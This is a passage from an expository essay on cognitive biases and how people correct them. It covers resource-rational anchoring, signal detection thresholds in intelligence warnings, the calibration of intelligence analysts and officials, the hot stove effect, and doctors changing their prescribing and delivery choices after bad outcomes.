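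The example also predicts how long the person should think when the penalties change. If each minute of error loses 2 points, the person should think for four rounds. If each round of thinking loses 6 points and each minute of error loses 1, the person should stop after two. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) tested these predictions in two experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. Participants estimated when buses would arrive, according to *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020). They adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether the experimenters provided the anchor or participants came up with their own.

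This is good evidence because the experimenters set the costs beforehand, rather than looking afterward for costs that would make people's adjustments reasonable. But it doesn't show that people stopped at exactly the right point, since someone could respond to both costs and still think too little.

Other researchers doubt that people adjust in this way. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues preregistered a test of the idea that people move steadily away from an anchor and stop too soon, and found no evidence of one-way adjustment. That counts against the simple process in the table, but is less of a problem for Lieder and Griffiths's own model, which *Pause before action* (2025) describes in detail. In that model, people consider small random changes to their estimate and are more likely to accept a change that makes it more plausible, so an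 estimate can sometimes move back towards the anchor. The disagreement still makes the explanation of anchoring less certain than it seems from the experiments on costs.

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a model that can explain more than one bias. In it, people consider a limited number of possibilities and then stop. People who stop early after receiving a starting value from someone else give an answer close to that value, and people who start from their own previous belief tend to repeat it.

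Resource-rational analysis sometimes shows that people think poorly. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judged whether more dots were moving left or right and earned points for correct answers. Participants could have earned points faster by deciding sooner, so they were thinking too much. Researchers who looked only at the participants' errors would probably have recommended more thought.

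Lieder and Griffiths describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Define the problem that a person has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. Specify which mental operations are available and what they cost.
3. Work out which method makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions fail, revise the assumptions and repeat the process, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

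The fifth step could allow a researcher to keep inventing mental limitations until people look rational. Lieder and Griffiths try to prevent this by asking researchers to base the limitations on existing evidence, and they allow the analysis to end with people still falling short. They also say it is too early to know how well people use their mental resources. They offer the method as a way to discover how people think rather than as a complete new standard for judging them.

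### Three kinds of bias in medicine

Amoretti and Lalumera combine several of these arguments in a classification of cognitive biases in medicine. Some biases lead to accurate judgements in the right conditions, some lead to inaccurate judgements but useful actions, and some do neither.

Biases of the first kind are reliable in "safe cognitive environments", where diseases follow stable patterns, test results and patients' accounts are trustworthy, and unusual cases are rare. During a flu epidemic, for example, a doctor who thinks of flu because of several recent cases will usually be right. The same habit became unreliable early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors tried to fit a new disease into familiar categories. Faulty equipment, exhausted staff and patients who conceal embarrassing facts can also make an environment unsafe.

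Amoretti and Lalumera's second kind of bias is useful when a doctor has to act before knowing the truth. They describe a patient with two days of ear pain and fever. Bacterial ear infections cause these symptoms, but it doesn't follow that anyone with the symptoms has a bacterial infection. A doctor who makes that inference and prescribes an antibiotic has reasoned badly, but may still have done the right thing if treatment is unlikely to cause harm and tests are slow or unavailable.

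The third kind of bias produces wrong judgements and has no compensating practical benefit. Amoretti and Lalumera suggest that base-rate neglect, overconfidence and blind obedience to authority are of this kind, and that hospitals should concentrate on reducing them.

The classification improves on treating every bias as a defect. It also explains why the remedy for an error may be to fix a laboratory or hire more staff rather than to retrain a doctor. But reviewers can misuse it. An environment is safe if unusual cases are rare, so some will still occur in a safe environment. A reviewer who calls the environment unsafe because one patient turned out to be unusual is again judging by the outcome.

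McKay and Efferson's distinction between belief and action also weakens the ear infection example. A doctor who thinks a bacterial infection is only 30 percent likely can still prescribe the antibiotic because waiting seems riskier. The prescription is then justified without any faulty inference, so the example doesn't support the bias. The example also assumes that antibiotics do little harm, which is less clear when doctors prescribe them to many people and bacteria become resistant.

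It is hard to say in advance which processes belong to the third group. Haselton and Nettle argue that excessive optimism about one's own prospects can be useful when little is lost by trying and failing, while Amoretti and Lalumera suggest that overconfidence has no such benefit. Apparent base-rate neglect may also be a response to the stakes. Amoretti and Lalumera accept that the same process can belong to different groups in different situations, so we can't tell from a bias's name whether it did any harm.

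### Could any decision be excused this way?

One objection to these defences is that an inventive person could use them to excuse anything. Treating a patient with a 1 percent risk is reasonable if a missed case is more than 99 times as bad as a needless treatment. Leaving a patient with a 30 percent risk untreated is reasonable if a missed case is less than about 2.3 times as bad. Someone can justify any single decision by choosing how bad each error is, just as a reviewer can almost always find a bias that fits a failure.

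McKay and Efferson show that the problem is worse if the decision-maker's beliefs are also unknown. A doctor who is quick to treat may think the disease is likely, may think that missing it would be terrible, or may be sure that missing it is the worse error but only slightly worse. Countless combinations of these beliefs would produce the same behaviour. If only the behaviour is known, they write, "there are just too many free parameters".

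They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett on searching for food. Participants saw a sequence of hits and misses on a computer and guessed what would come next. They received the same payment for each correct guess, so unequal costs couldn't explain their tendency to expect streaks. But the sequence was random, like a series of coin flips, so even someone who knew this could have guessed in streaks without earning less on average. To show that a belief is biased, researchers need a task in which accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices.

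To defend a doctor's threshold, a hospital needs evidence about the possible harms that doesn't come from the decision itself. It can find out how much late treatment harms patients, how often treatment causes side effects, and how patients compare the two. It should also ask who bears each harm, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a test that serves the doctor but not the patient.

The probability estimates need checking too. Suppose doctors left 500 patients untreated because they judged each one's risk of having the disease to be 4 percent. If they were right, about 20 of the patients should have it. If 60 do, the real risk was about 12 percent, and the expected harm from waiting was 0.12 × 19 = 2.28 per patient, compared with 0.88 from treating. The policy then can't be defended as the best available, however reasonable each decision looked. The hospital needs the records of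 all 500 patients to check this, including those who didn't have the disease.

A doctor's other decisions can also weaken the defence that a failure came from the best available policy. Treating a patient at 3 percent risk is justified only if a missed case is at least 32 times as bad as a needless treatment. Leaving a similar patient untreated at 8 percent risk is justified only if a missed case is at most 11.5 times as bad, so the same doctor can't justify both choices. The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study were inconsistent in this way. They tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, which a single risk threshold would not easily explain.

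Anyone who defends a shortcut for its simplicity has to show that it predicts new cases from the same setting better than the alternatives the doctor could have used. Success with German cities or airline customers isn't enough. Anyone who cites lack of time should show how long a fuller assessment takes, how many errors it prevents and what happens to other patients in the meantime. If people change their behaviour when the potential losses change, as in the bus experiments, either kind of loss becomes a more credible explanation, but that doesn't prove they chose the best threshold.

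Critics need the same kind of evidence. A reviewer who accepts that a patient's risk was 4 percent but says the doctor should have treated anyway assumes that a missed case is at least 24 times as bad as a needless treatment. That assumption may be true, but the fact that this patient had the disease is not evidence for it.

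## How correcting a bias can produce the opposite error

After reviewers blame a failure on a bias, they usually tell people to guard against it in future. The social theorist Jon Elster names three ways this can go wrong. A person may correct too little, correct for a bias that was never there, or overcorrect and make the opposite error.

Suppose an employer reads two good letters about a job candidate and would score the candidate at 70 out of 100. A third letter is critical, but the employer then learns that it is irrelevant and tries to undo its effect. The right score is still 70:

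| Mistake | Points the letter really took off | Points the employer adds back | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient correction | 10 | 4 | 64 |
| Unnecessary correction | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Overcorrection | 10 | 15 | 75 |

The employer knows which letter to ignore, but has to guess how much difference it made. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to remove an unwanted influence, people have to notice it, want to correct for it, know which way it pushed them and how far, and be able to change their judgement accordingly. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed a similar account, in which people adjust according to their own theories of how things influence them, so someone with a wrong theory can correct conscientiously and end up further from the truth.

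*Overcorrection* (2004), a law journal article, describes an experiment with a choice much like the employer's. One job candidate had two positive letters. Another also had a negative letter, which participants later learned was irrelevant. Participants should have rated the candidates equally, but they rated the second one higher. This fits the last row of the table, although some participants may just have sympathized with the second candidate for nearly being harmed by the letter. *Overcorrection* argues that the same thing can happen in court when one side presents evidence and the other refutes it.

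Elster thinks deliberate attempts to remove one's own biases have little value because they can produce the opposite error. People can learn to distrust their judgement, he says, but improving it is harder.

### Warning more readily

Suppose an intelligence analyst warns of a possible threat when the evidence seems strong enough. The analyst warns about 69 percent of real threats (hits) and 31 percent of harmless cases (false alarms). After criticism for missing a threat, the analyst starts warning on weaker evidence. Hits rise to 84 percent, but false alarms also rise, to 50 percent.

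These figures fit a simple version of signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless cases and another, centred further up the scale, for real threats. The further apart the two centres are, the better the analyst's discrimination. Researchers measure the distance in standard deviations and call it d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

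Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 69 percent into about 0.5, 84 percent into about 1, and 31 percent into about −0.5. So d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 before the change and 1 − 0 = 1 after it. The analyst has moved the threshold for warning but is no better at telling threats from harmless cases.

If 100 out of 1,000 cases are real threats, the results look like this:

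| | Hits | False alarms | Threats missed | Needless warnings | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 69% | 31% | 31 | 279 | 1 |
| Same analyst, warning more readily | 84% | 50% | 16 | 450 | 1 |
| Analyst with better discrimination | 84% | 31% | 16 | 279 | 1.5 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 15 misses and adds 171 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 171/15, or about 11.4, times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the cases were real threats, a miss would only have to be about 1.3 times as bad. Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide when to treat an unlikely disease. Lowering the threshold is usually worthwhile if a false alarm takes an afternoon to check, but it may not be if a false alarm helps to start a war.

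The agency should also consider that readers will have slightly more reason to ignore the next warning, because the share that turn out to be right falls from 20 percent to 16 percent. An analyst who got better at telling which cases warrant a warning could prevent the same 15 misses without these disadvantages.

### Accountability ping-pong

Critics accused American intelligence agencies of both kinds of error within a few years. They said the agencies had failed to "connect the dots" before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later that analysts had connected too many dots when they wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

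*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, describes a cycle in which an agency that has missed a threat lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" or the "beta-shift cycle". Beta is a symbol that signal detection theorists use for the threshold.

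Suppose two forecasters have to say which authoritarian governments are unstable. They are equally good at telling stable governments from unstable ones, but one tolerates many false alarms to avoid a miss and the other tolerates many misses to avoid a false alarm. For some countries the evidence is ambiguous or points the wrong way, so both will make errors, and pressure can only change which errors they make. Better methods could give both of them more hits and fewer false alarms without changing either one's view of which error is worse.

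The same cycle can affect how an agency is organized. After September 11, reviewers told agencies to share more information, and the resulting network gave a soldier in Iraq access to thousands of confidential documents, which reached WikiLeaks in 2010. Critics had at first complained that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) stayed out of the network, but Tetlock and Mellers point out that this decision later looked wise.

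The account is plausible, but two famous failures can't establish it. They concerned different questions, and missing a terrorist plot need not have caused the mistake about Iraq. Both are also famous because they went wrong, so they can't show whether the agencies' hit and false-alarm rates changed between them. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that their curves are speculative and that nobody knows how well the agencies tell real threats from false ones or how much they could improve. They expect constant blame to make this harder to find out, because an agency facing criticism has a reason to keep its track record vague.

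Analysts can also defend a false alarm as the right mistake to make. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the argument that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that analysts may reasonably inflate the probability of the more serious danger if nothing else will produce the right policy. This is a better reason to warn early than to inflate the probability, because a policymaker who already acts on a low probability of attack would count the danger twice if given an inflated one.

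### Techniques against bias

Agencies also responded to the two failures by requiring analysts to use structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures for working through a problem, such as listing the assumptions behind a conclusion and questioning each one. A 2004 American law made them compulsory, and Britain adopted similar reforms.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, gives reasons to use these techniques. They make an analyst's reasoning visible so colleagues can challenge it, and they address problems such as settling on the first plausible explanation. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But Artner and colleagues found that no agency was routinely measuring whether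 the techniques improved analysis. The few existing experiments had mixed results. In a 2004 experiment, a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

In that technique, the analyst lists the possible explanations and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each one, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show what this can do:

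| | Ratings for five pieces of evidence | Total of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

The technique ranks B as more likely than A because there is less evidence against B, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly favour A. A rule that gives supporting evidence no weight seems to overcorrect for confirmation bias.

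Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half learned it beforehand and had to use it, and the others could work as they liked. All of them read about a detained man and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

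A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 percent for the four tribes, and then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61 percent. The researchers could see when someone's probabilities broke the rules, so unlike the employer with the irrelevant letter, they didn't have to guess how far anyone had been from the truth. The experiment used one invented problem and fairly inexperienced analysts, so it doesn't show whether the technique helps a team working on a real case for weeks.

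### Forecasters who were too cautious

David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in 2018 that intelligence agencies make a mistake by training analysts to avoid overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. The two are opposite errors on the same scale, and a general warning against overconfidence also reaches analysts who are already underconfident. Mandel and Tetlock expected such warnings to make analysts generally less confident without improving their thinking.

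Underconfidence can do harm too. Suppose a government will evacuate its embassy if its analyst puts the chance of an attack above 70 percent. If the evidence supports 85 percent and the analyst cautiously reports 60, the government will leave its staff in place.

Mandel had already found underconfidence in real intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Experts then determined whether each event had happened.

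The analysts' forecasts were very good, putting the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their main fault was giving probabilities too close to the middle, and on average their confidence was 7.6 percentage points lower than their results justified. Their median underconfidence was 10.6 points on hard questions and 4.4 points on easier ones, whereas people usually become overconfident on hard questions. They were also more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

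Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The results fit this explanation, since both difficulty and importance give an analyst more reason to fear being wrong. But the study didn't compare analysts who had heard warnings about overconfidence with analysts who hadn't, so it can't show that the warnings caused the caution.

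Mandel and Barnes then corrected the forecasts with a formula. If f is the original probability, the new one is:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is above 1, the formula moves every probability away from 50 percent. The best value was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75 percent into about 92 percent. It reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It would probably do less well on new forecasts, because the researchers chose it to fit these ones. They also tried a simpler version that used only the points on the analysts' own scale. It was nearly as accurate, but it turned every 90 percent into a certainty, so an agency using it could call an event certain that then failed to happen.

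Tetlock doubted that the study showed as much as it seemed to. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) points out that 96 percent of the forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and that the analysts were almost perfectly right on more than half of them. The questions may have been easy. Experts rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when hindsight could have influenced them.

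This objection matters for the finding of underconfidence as well as the finding of skill. The researchers themselves wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that it is hard to be overconfident when one is right most of the time. People who are right 94 percent of the time are overconfident only if they are more than 94 percent sure on average. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts and again found underconfidence in those they could score. It found no evidence that the forecasts were good mainly because the topics were easy.

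### Officials who were too sure

A much larger study found the opposite error. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four defence colleges. The officials came from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. Most questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

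Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups surveyed were overconfident, and 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

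Friedman measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 1. Someone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. The officials had some knowledge, since statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

In the survey, respondents also tended to believe whatever statement a question contained. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the totals averaged 110 percent, and 244 of them were above 100. Random errors of memory can't easily explain this, since they should cancel out for a statement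 and its opposite. In 2002, asking analysts whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to make nuclear fuel could have biased them towards saying yes, though the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman therefore advises agencies to have analysts divide the probability among several explanations rather than judge one alone.

To see whether training would help, Friedman gave some officials a short text before the survey, which they spent an average of two minutes reading. It said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better if they had been less certain. The 689 officials who received the text scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't.

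This is good evidence that a one-directional warning can help people who are overconfident. Friedman found that greater caution explained about 91 percent of the improvement. Officials' answers averaged 23 percentage points away from 50 percent with the training, compared with 28 without it. So the training mainly reduced confidence, and there is little sign that it made officials better at telling true statements from false ones. It was also what Elster would call an insufficient correction, because the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered "50 percent" every time.

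The officials were answering a survey, and Friedman accepts that they would put more effort into a real decision. The results describe their first impressions, which colleagues and managers may correct before an agency publishes anything. The Canadian forecasts had already been through that process. The choice of questions may also explain part of the difference. The colleges checked that Friedman's questions were relevant, but the questions weren't a random sample of the judgments officials have to make, and difficult questions tend to make people look overconfident.

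Both findings can therefore be correct, and they call for opposite corrections. The table compares what people said with a figure that would have been closer to the truth. For the first two groups, this is how often the statements or events turned out to be true. For the Canadian analysts, it is Mandel and Barnes's corrected figure:

| | Probability given | Better figure |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 80% | 55% |
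| Volunteers in a forecasting tournament | 80% | 75% |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 75% | 90% |

When security professionals think something is likely, Friedman advises them to put its chances closer to 60 percent than to 90. Following this advice would have helped most of the officials in the survey but made the Canadian analysts less accurate.

### The same training, two results

An experiment with another group of Canadian analysts shows how this can happen. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course meant to improve calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

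Each test had two parts. In one, the analysts had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. In the other, they judged whether statements comparing the populations of two cities were true, and said how confident they were. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the comparisons. Afterwards, they were less overconfident about the ranges but even more underconfident about the comparisons.

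The analysts' overall overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points before the course to 1 afterwards, but this average of the two parts is misleading because opposite errors almost cancelled out. Kelly and Mandel's other figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by at least 14 points about the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 about the comparisons.

The course may explain the result. It taught trainees that most people are overconfident, advised them to begin with extremely wide ranges, and had them imagine that each answer was wrong and explain why. An underconfident person who follows this advice will become more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training made analysts less confident without making them better at knowing when they were right.

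No comparison group took both tests without the course, so practice or slightly different questions could have had some effect. The analysts' changes on the ranges were also unrelated to their changes on the comparisons, whereas the two should have been related if the course had simply lowered each person's confidence by a certain amount. The evidence for a general loss of confidence is therefore stronger for the group than for any one analyst. Even so, a researcher would have called the course a success after testing only the ranges, but harmful after testing only the comparisons.

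Doctors may react to feedback in a similar way. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases, and about half received feedback on their performance. Feedback made no significant difference to their overall calibration. But for the cases residents got right, average confidence was lower with feedback (5.90) than without it (6.49). For the cases they got wrong, the averages were 5.11 and 5.30, too close to count as a difference. If this result holds up, feedback lowered residents' confidence mainly in their correct diagnoses. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

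### Measuring the error first

Failures are a poor guide to which way to correct a bias. The Canadian analysts put about 6 percent of their forecasts, or roughly 90, on the wrong side of 50 percent, and in nearly all of them were too sure of something that turned out to be false. A reviewer who read only those 90 would find overconfidence almost everywhere and recommend more caution, even though the other 1,400 or so forecasts show that the analysts were already too cautious.

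To tell whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident, an agency has to write down probabilities in advance and keep the results of all its forecasts. It can then group the forecasts by the probability given. Analysts are overconfident at the 80 percent level if events they called 80 percent likely happen 65 percent of the time, and underconfident if those events happen 95 percent of the time.

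Telling overconfidence from chance takes a lot of forecasts. Suppose a unit has made 20 forecasts at 80 percent and only 13 of them, or 65 percent, came true. A perfectly calibrated unit would get 13 or fewer about 9 percent of the time by chance, so telling the analysts to be more cautious could easily be an unnecessary correction. If 325 out of 500 forecasts had come true, which is also 65 percent, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

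The agency should also measure different kinds of judgement separately, since the same people can err in both directions. Friedman describes a study of 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts, who were overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others. Errors can also change over time. In a study of 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, American intelligence was quite overconfident at first but later improved. A correction based on the early judgements would have been too large for the later ones.

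It helps to measure analysts' discrimination, meaning their ability to separate threats from harmless cases, as well as their confidence. If trained analysts give lower probabilities to everything, their calibration may improve while their discrimination stays the same. Agencies that record only one overall score may not notice that only calibration has improved.

The same correction can also be made twice if people don't know who has already made it. Friedman tells officials to move their own estimates closer to 50 percent and to do the same with advice from others. If an adviser has already reduced 90 percent to 60, a listener who follows the same rule will reduce it again. Mandel and Barnes saw that their own proposal could have the opposite effect, moving estimates too far from 50 percent. Policymakers who have learned that an agency is too cautious may already read its "75 percent" as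 90, so if the agency starts reporting 90, it has to tell them to stop adjusting.

Good calibration doesn't determine how readily an analyst should warn. The Brier score penalizes overestimating and underestimating a danger equally, but Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts shouldn't expect public praise if their only mistake was to miss World War III. An analyst can report a 10 percent chance of war as 10 percent and leave policymakers to decide whether that is enough to act on.

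## Does calling heuristics errors discourage better decisions?

People who overcorrect for a bias usually keep the same policy and apply it more or less readily. They can also give the policy up, and one argument against bias explanations is that they encourage this. The argument has three premises:

1. Reviewers call policies biased mainly when the policies fail.
2. People who hear that a policy is biased abandon it instead of adjusting it.
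3. Abandoning these policies makes results worse on average.

Abandoning a policy can be much worse than adjusting it. Suppose a drug would benefit 80 of a doctor's 100 patients by 3 points of health each and harm the other 20, who bleed easily, by 4 points each. Treating everyone gains 80 × 3 − 20 × 4 = 160 points. If the doctor stops using the drug after a patient bleeds, the gain falls to zero. If the doctor instead learns to recognize the 20 patients who bleed easily and treats only the other 80, the gain rises to 240.

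### Which policies reviewers call biased

The claim that decisions are more likely to be called biased after they fail is true of most case reviews, since hospitals mainly investigate what went wrong and physicians find more biases in a workup when the diagnosis seems wrong. But laboratory experiments and studies of all of a hospital's patients can reveal a bias even when nothing has gone wrong.

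People are also less likely to criticize a flawed policy when it succeeds. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2024) gave medical scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Participants were more likely to continue a dubious treatment, or recommend continuing it, if symptoms had improved slightly after it began, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence.

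It is less clear that people abandon a policy after a critical review. *Investigators are human too*, a paper on outcome bias among people who investigate patient-safety incidents, says that the overwhelming majority of recommendations from serious incident investigations count as "weak". Most are meant to change how individuals behave, through reminders, rewritten policies or retraining. A doctor reminded to be careful may carry on as before.

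### The hot stove effect

People can abandon a good policy even if nobody criticizes it. Suppose a risky option gains 10 or loses 6 with equal chance, for an average gain of 2, and the alternative pays nothing. Half of all beginners lose 6 on their first try. If they quit at once, they will keep believing that the option loses money, because they never see another result.

The beginners who win 10 on their first try are wrong too, because they greatly overestimate the option. But they keep choosing it, and over many tries they learn that it is worth about 2. If the quitters still believe it is worth −6 and the others have learned the truth, the average belief is −2, a loss, even though the option is profitable.

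Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March offered it as another explanation for why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and resist change, which others usually attribute to character or culture. The beginners in the example can seem to dislike risk just because they stop choosing whatever has done badly so far.

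In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell writes that this way of learning corrects overestimates but not underestimates. He extends the theory to people who choose a disappointing option less often but don't abandon it. They still gather less evidence about the options they underrate. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe the hot stove effect as one of several lasting biases that can develop when people learn from their own repeated choices.

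Quitting only when the running total falls below zero doesn't solve the problem. Half of all beginners still leave after the first try, another eighth after the third, and about 72 percent leave eventually. It works better to try the option ten times before judging it, because only 17 percent of beginners will then have a negative total.

Persisting loses more when the option is bad. If it pays +6 or −10, ten tries lose 20 on average, while continuing until the first loss, however long that takes, loses only 4. With the good option, ten tries gain 20 on average and quitting at the first loss gains 4. If good and bad options are equally common, ten tries do no worse on average than quitting at the first loss, and the person can use what they learned afterwards.

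The effect depends on people learning only from what they choose. A doctor who stops using a drug can still learn about it from clinical trials or colleagues' patients. The effect can occur without anyone using the word "bias". Using the word could make things worse if it led people to abandon a policy sooner or led colleagues never to try it, but the theory doesn't show that it does either.

### Doctors after a bad outcome

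Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause strokes. Warfarin reduces the risk by making blood less likely to clot, but it can also cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used health records from Ontario to see how doctors reacted when a patient on warfarin had a serious bleed. They found 530 doctors who had treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after. For each doctor, they compared the last patient before the bleed with the first one after it.

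The share of these patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5 percent before the bleed to 41.9 percent afterwards. The researchers made the same comparison for 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin, which might have prevented it. For these doctors, the share was 36.9 percent before the stroke and 35.9 percent afterwards.

They also looked at patients whom the doctors treated later. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the odds of a patient receiving warfarin did not change, after allowing for differences between patients:

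| Days after the event | Odds ratio after a bleed on warfarin | Odds ratio after a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

The lowest ratio, 0.60, means about 36 percent of patients received warfarin instead of 48 percent. The same doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, another kind of heart drug, as often as before, so they probably hadn't become reluctant to prescribe in general.

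None of the changes after a stroke was statistically significant. But the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 30 percent or more in the odds, and the last two ratios are above 1, so doctors may also have reacted to strokes, though less strongly. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that a dramatic bleed comes to mind easily and that doctors regret harm from a treatment more than harm from withholding one. They measured the change in prescribing but not what the doctors were thinking.

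These doctors cut back on warfarin without abandoning it. That could have been sensible if they withheld it from the patients most likely to bleed, but the averages can't show whether they did. About 92 percent of the patients were at high risk of stroke, so many of those who went without it probably needed it.

The study didn't measure what happened to the later patients. Suppose warfarin prevents three strokes and causes one serious bleed a year for every 100 people who take it. If the share of patients taking it fell by 12 percentage points, 1,000 patients would have about 3.6 more strokes and 1.2 fewer serious bleeds each year.

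An official label could have a similar effect. Nakamura, a cancer researcher, cited the warfarin result in a submission to a Japanese government committee that was considering compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs. The committee had to decide how to treat cases where doctors used a drug improperly. Nakamura warned that a finding of improper use could itself invite lawsuits and make doctors hold back treatment. The warning resembles the worry about the word "bias", but it is a prediction, and the label would bring legal risk.

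Doctors who deliver babies react differently. The health economist Manasvini Singh studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors over 21 years at two American hospitals. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, complications in a vaginal delivery made the doctor 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient. Complications in a caesarean made a switch to vaginal delivery 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely. The ranges reflect different statistical models.

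In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh estimates that switching delivery methods after a complication accounts for about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital each year. The next mother or baby was more likely to die when doctors switched after a complication than when they switched after a delivery without one. In *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, Li and Colby (2021) describe the harm as small but real, and note that the switching appeared under 2,560 versions of the statistical analysis.

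Only the most recent delivery mattered, and Li and Colby report that the effect disappeared when deliveries were more than 72 hours apart, so these doctors weren't abandoning a method. In the warfarin study, the change was still visible after nine months. The hot stove effect may explain part of the difference, because an obstetrician has to keep using both methods and keeps seeing them succeed, while a doctor who prescribes less warfarin sees fewer patients do well on it. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and obstetricians with more experience switched more often.

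Reacting to one bad outcome can be reasonable. Singh points out that a doctor who has missed a diagnosis may order more tests for later patients, which is an improvement if the doctor was ordering too few before. Switching delivery methods after a complication has no such justification, since nothing suggests that it prevents further complications.

Some doctors adjust deliberately. Laverty, Stevenson and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*, interviewed 15 British surgeons about an operation that had harmed a patient. One became more conservative for a while. Another concluded that their own technique for joining arteries needed work and went to watch colleagues do it. A third thought a bad outcome was no reason to change a decision that had been right. The surgeons also felt pressure from others, and one had thought about changing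 a decision because of what colleagues might think, without believing the decision was wrong. Interviews with 15 volunteers can't show how common each reaction is, but they are evidence against the idea that people simply give up after a failure.

### Basketball coaches after a narrow loss

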